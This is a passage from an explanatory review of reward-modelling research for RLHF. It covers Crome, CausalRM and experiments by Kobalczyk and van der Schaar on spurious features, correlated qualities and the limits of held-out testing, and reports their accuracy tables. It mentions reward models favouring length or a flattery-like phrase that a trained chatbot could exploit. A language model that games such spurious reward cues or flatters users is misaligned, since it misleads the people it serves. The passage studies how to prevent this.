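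The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle. With a weaker oracle, Gemma-3-27B, Crome still averaged 85.2% when the reward model read both answers together. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit comes from more than the oracle's knowledge. That is plausible, but two language models from the same company may share misconceptions, so we can learn little from this result about errors they share.

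The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, the error grows only slowly with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a relevant quality never changes a spurious feature. The longer explanation of the blue sky breaks this assumption, and the neutral pairs are included because of such cases.

### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model instead of the data. A standard reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates a score from it. CausalRM, the paper's model, first converts h into two shorter lists and calculates the score only from the "causal" list, c. The "non-causal" list, n, is supposed to hold everything else, such as length and style.

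Several terms in the loss encourage this division. One rewards the model for predicting people's choices from c, and another limits how much information c can hold. A third requires that h can be reconstructed from c and n together, so that the model does not discard information. Finally, a separate network learns to predict people's choices from n, and training changes n to make this harder.

CausalRM predicted choices slightly better than the best of three other reward models. It was 70.1% accurate on familiar kinds of mathematics problems, compared with 68.3%, and 72.3% accurate on familiar kinds of dialogue, compared with 71.1%. The gains on unfamiliar datasets were 2.6 points for mathematics and 1.6 for dialogue. A language model trained with CausalRM's scores answered 74.0% of the familiar mathematics problems correctly, compared with 72.5% for the next best.

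The scores also varied very little with answer length. The other reward models in this test tended to score longer mathematical answers lower, so a length bias can favour short answers.

To test for flattery, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it equally often to both. The standard reward model's accuracy on familiar dialogue fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6%. The phrase is a simple stand-in for real flattery, which involves agreeing with what a particular user believes and is harder to separate from a good answer.

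It is also unclear why the method resisted the phrase. In the altered training data, a rule that chose the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time. The loss sorts information by whether it predicts people's choices, and nothing in the data identifies the phrase as spurious, so the phrase should end up in the causal list. The result is encouraging, but the objective does not guarantee that the information labeled "causal" is causal, as the designers intended.

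Crome relies on another model, its oracle, to define what counts as an improvement during training. CausalRM uses no oracle, but Yang and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-Max, to compare the final chatbots in their dialogue experiments. On familiar data, Qwen3-Max rated the chatbot trained with CausalRM better in 54.8% of comparisons and the one trained with a standard reward model better in 12.1%, with the rest tied. If Qwen3-Max is biased toward a certain style, these figures would reflect that bias too.

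### Structure with and without overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much worse a reward model performs when two relevant qualities usually occur together. They labelled pairs of answers using a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions three quarters, then trained reward models on 15,000 pairs each, varying the correlation between the two qualities.

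| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better are the most informative about the weights. If the differences between answers are normally distributed with correlation ρ, such pairs make up a share

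½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

of the data. This is 50% when ρ is 0 but only about 14% when ρ is 0.9. More of the same data would therefore help, but slowly. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so the problem is not confined to artificial cases.

In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether a better structure can make up for a lack of overlap. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues had relabelled, but this time gave the reward models the rater's criterion as an input. In the original data, each criterion came with its own type of prompt, and most of the harmlessness prompts were meant to provoke harm. They wanted to predict how people using one criterion would judge prompts of the other type.

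The basic model added the criterion to its other inputs. The two-headed model computed one set of features from the text and used a separate final part for each criterion. The adversarial model had the same structure, but training also changed the shared features so that another network could not predict the rater's criterion from them. Each of the three models trained on 30,000 comparisons, and the table shows their accuracy on cases where the criterion and the prompt type did not match.

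| Matching cases in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With no mismatched cases in training, all three designs scored below 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the adversarial model did worst. The training data for the model's helpfulness component included no prompts meant to provoke harm, so training could not correct its scores for such prompts.

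Once there was some overlap, the structured models made better use of it than the basic model did. The adversarial model did slightly better with 3,000 mismatched cases than the basic model with 9,000, and better with 6,000 than the basic model with 15,000. A good structure can therefore greatly reduce the number of informative examples a developer needs, but it cannot replace the first few thousand. Similarly, the climate emulator's energy constraint slowed the atmosphere's response but did not correct it without the randomised data.

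An ordinary test on held-back data would not have revealed the problem. On matching cases, the adversarial model scored 68.4% when its training data had no overlap and 66.3% when half its training cases were mismatched. A developer who saw only those scores would choose the dataset with no overlap, which left the model unable to handle mismatched cases.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest generating pairs of answers that differ in only one quality and asking people to explain their choices. Crome already generates pairs of roughly this kind, but its oracle also decides which answer is better. If people decided instead, their choices would be evidence of what they value, independent of the oracle's opinion. The oracle would still have to change one quality without changing others, and people would have to check whether it had.
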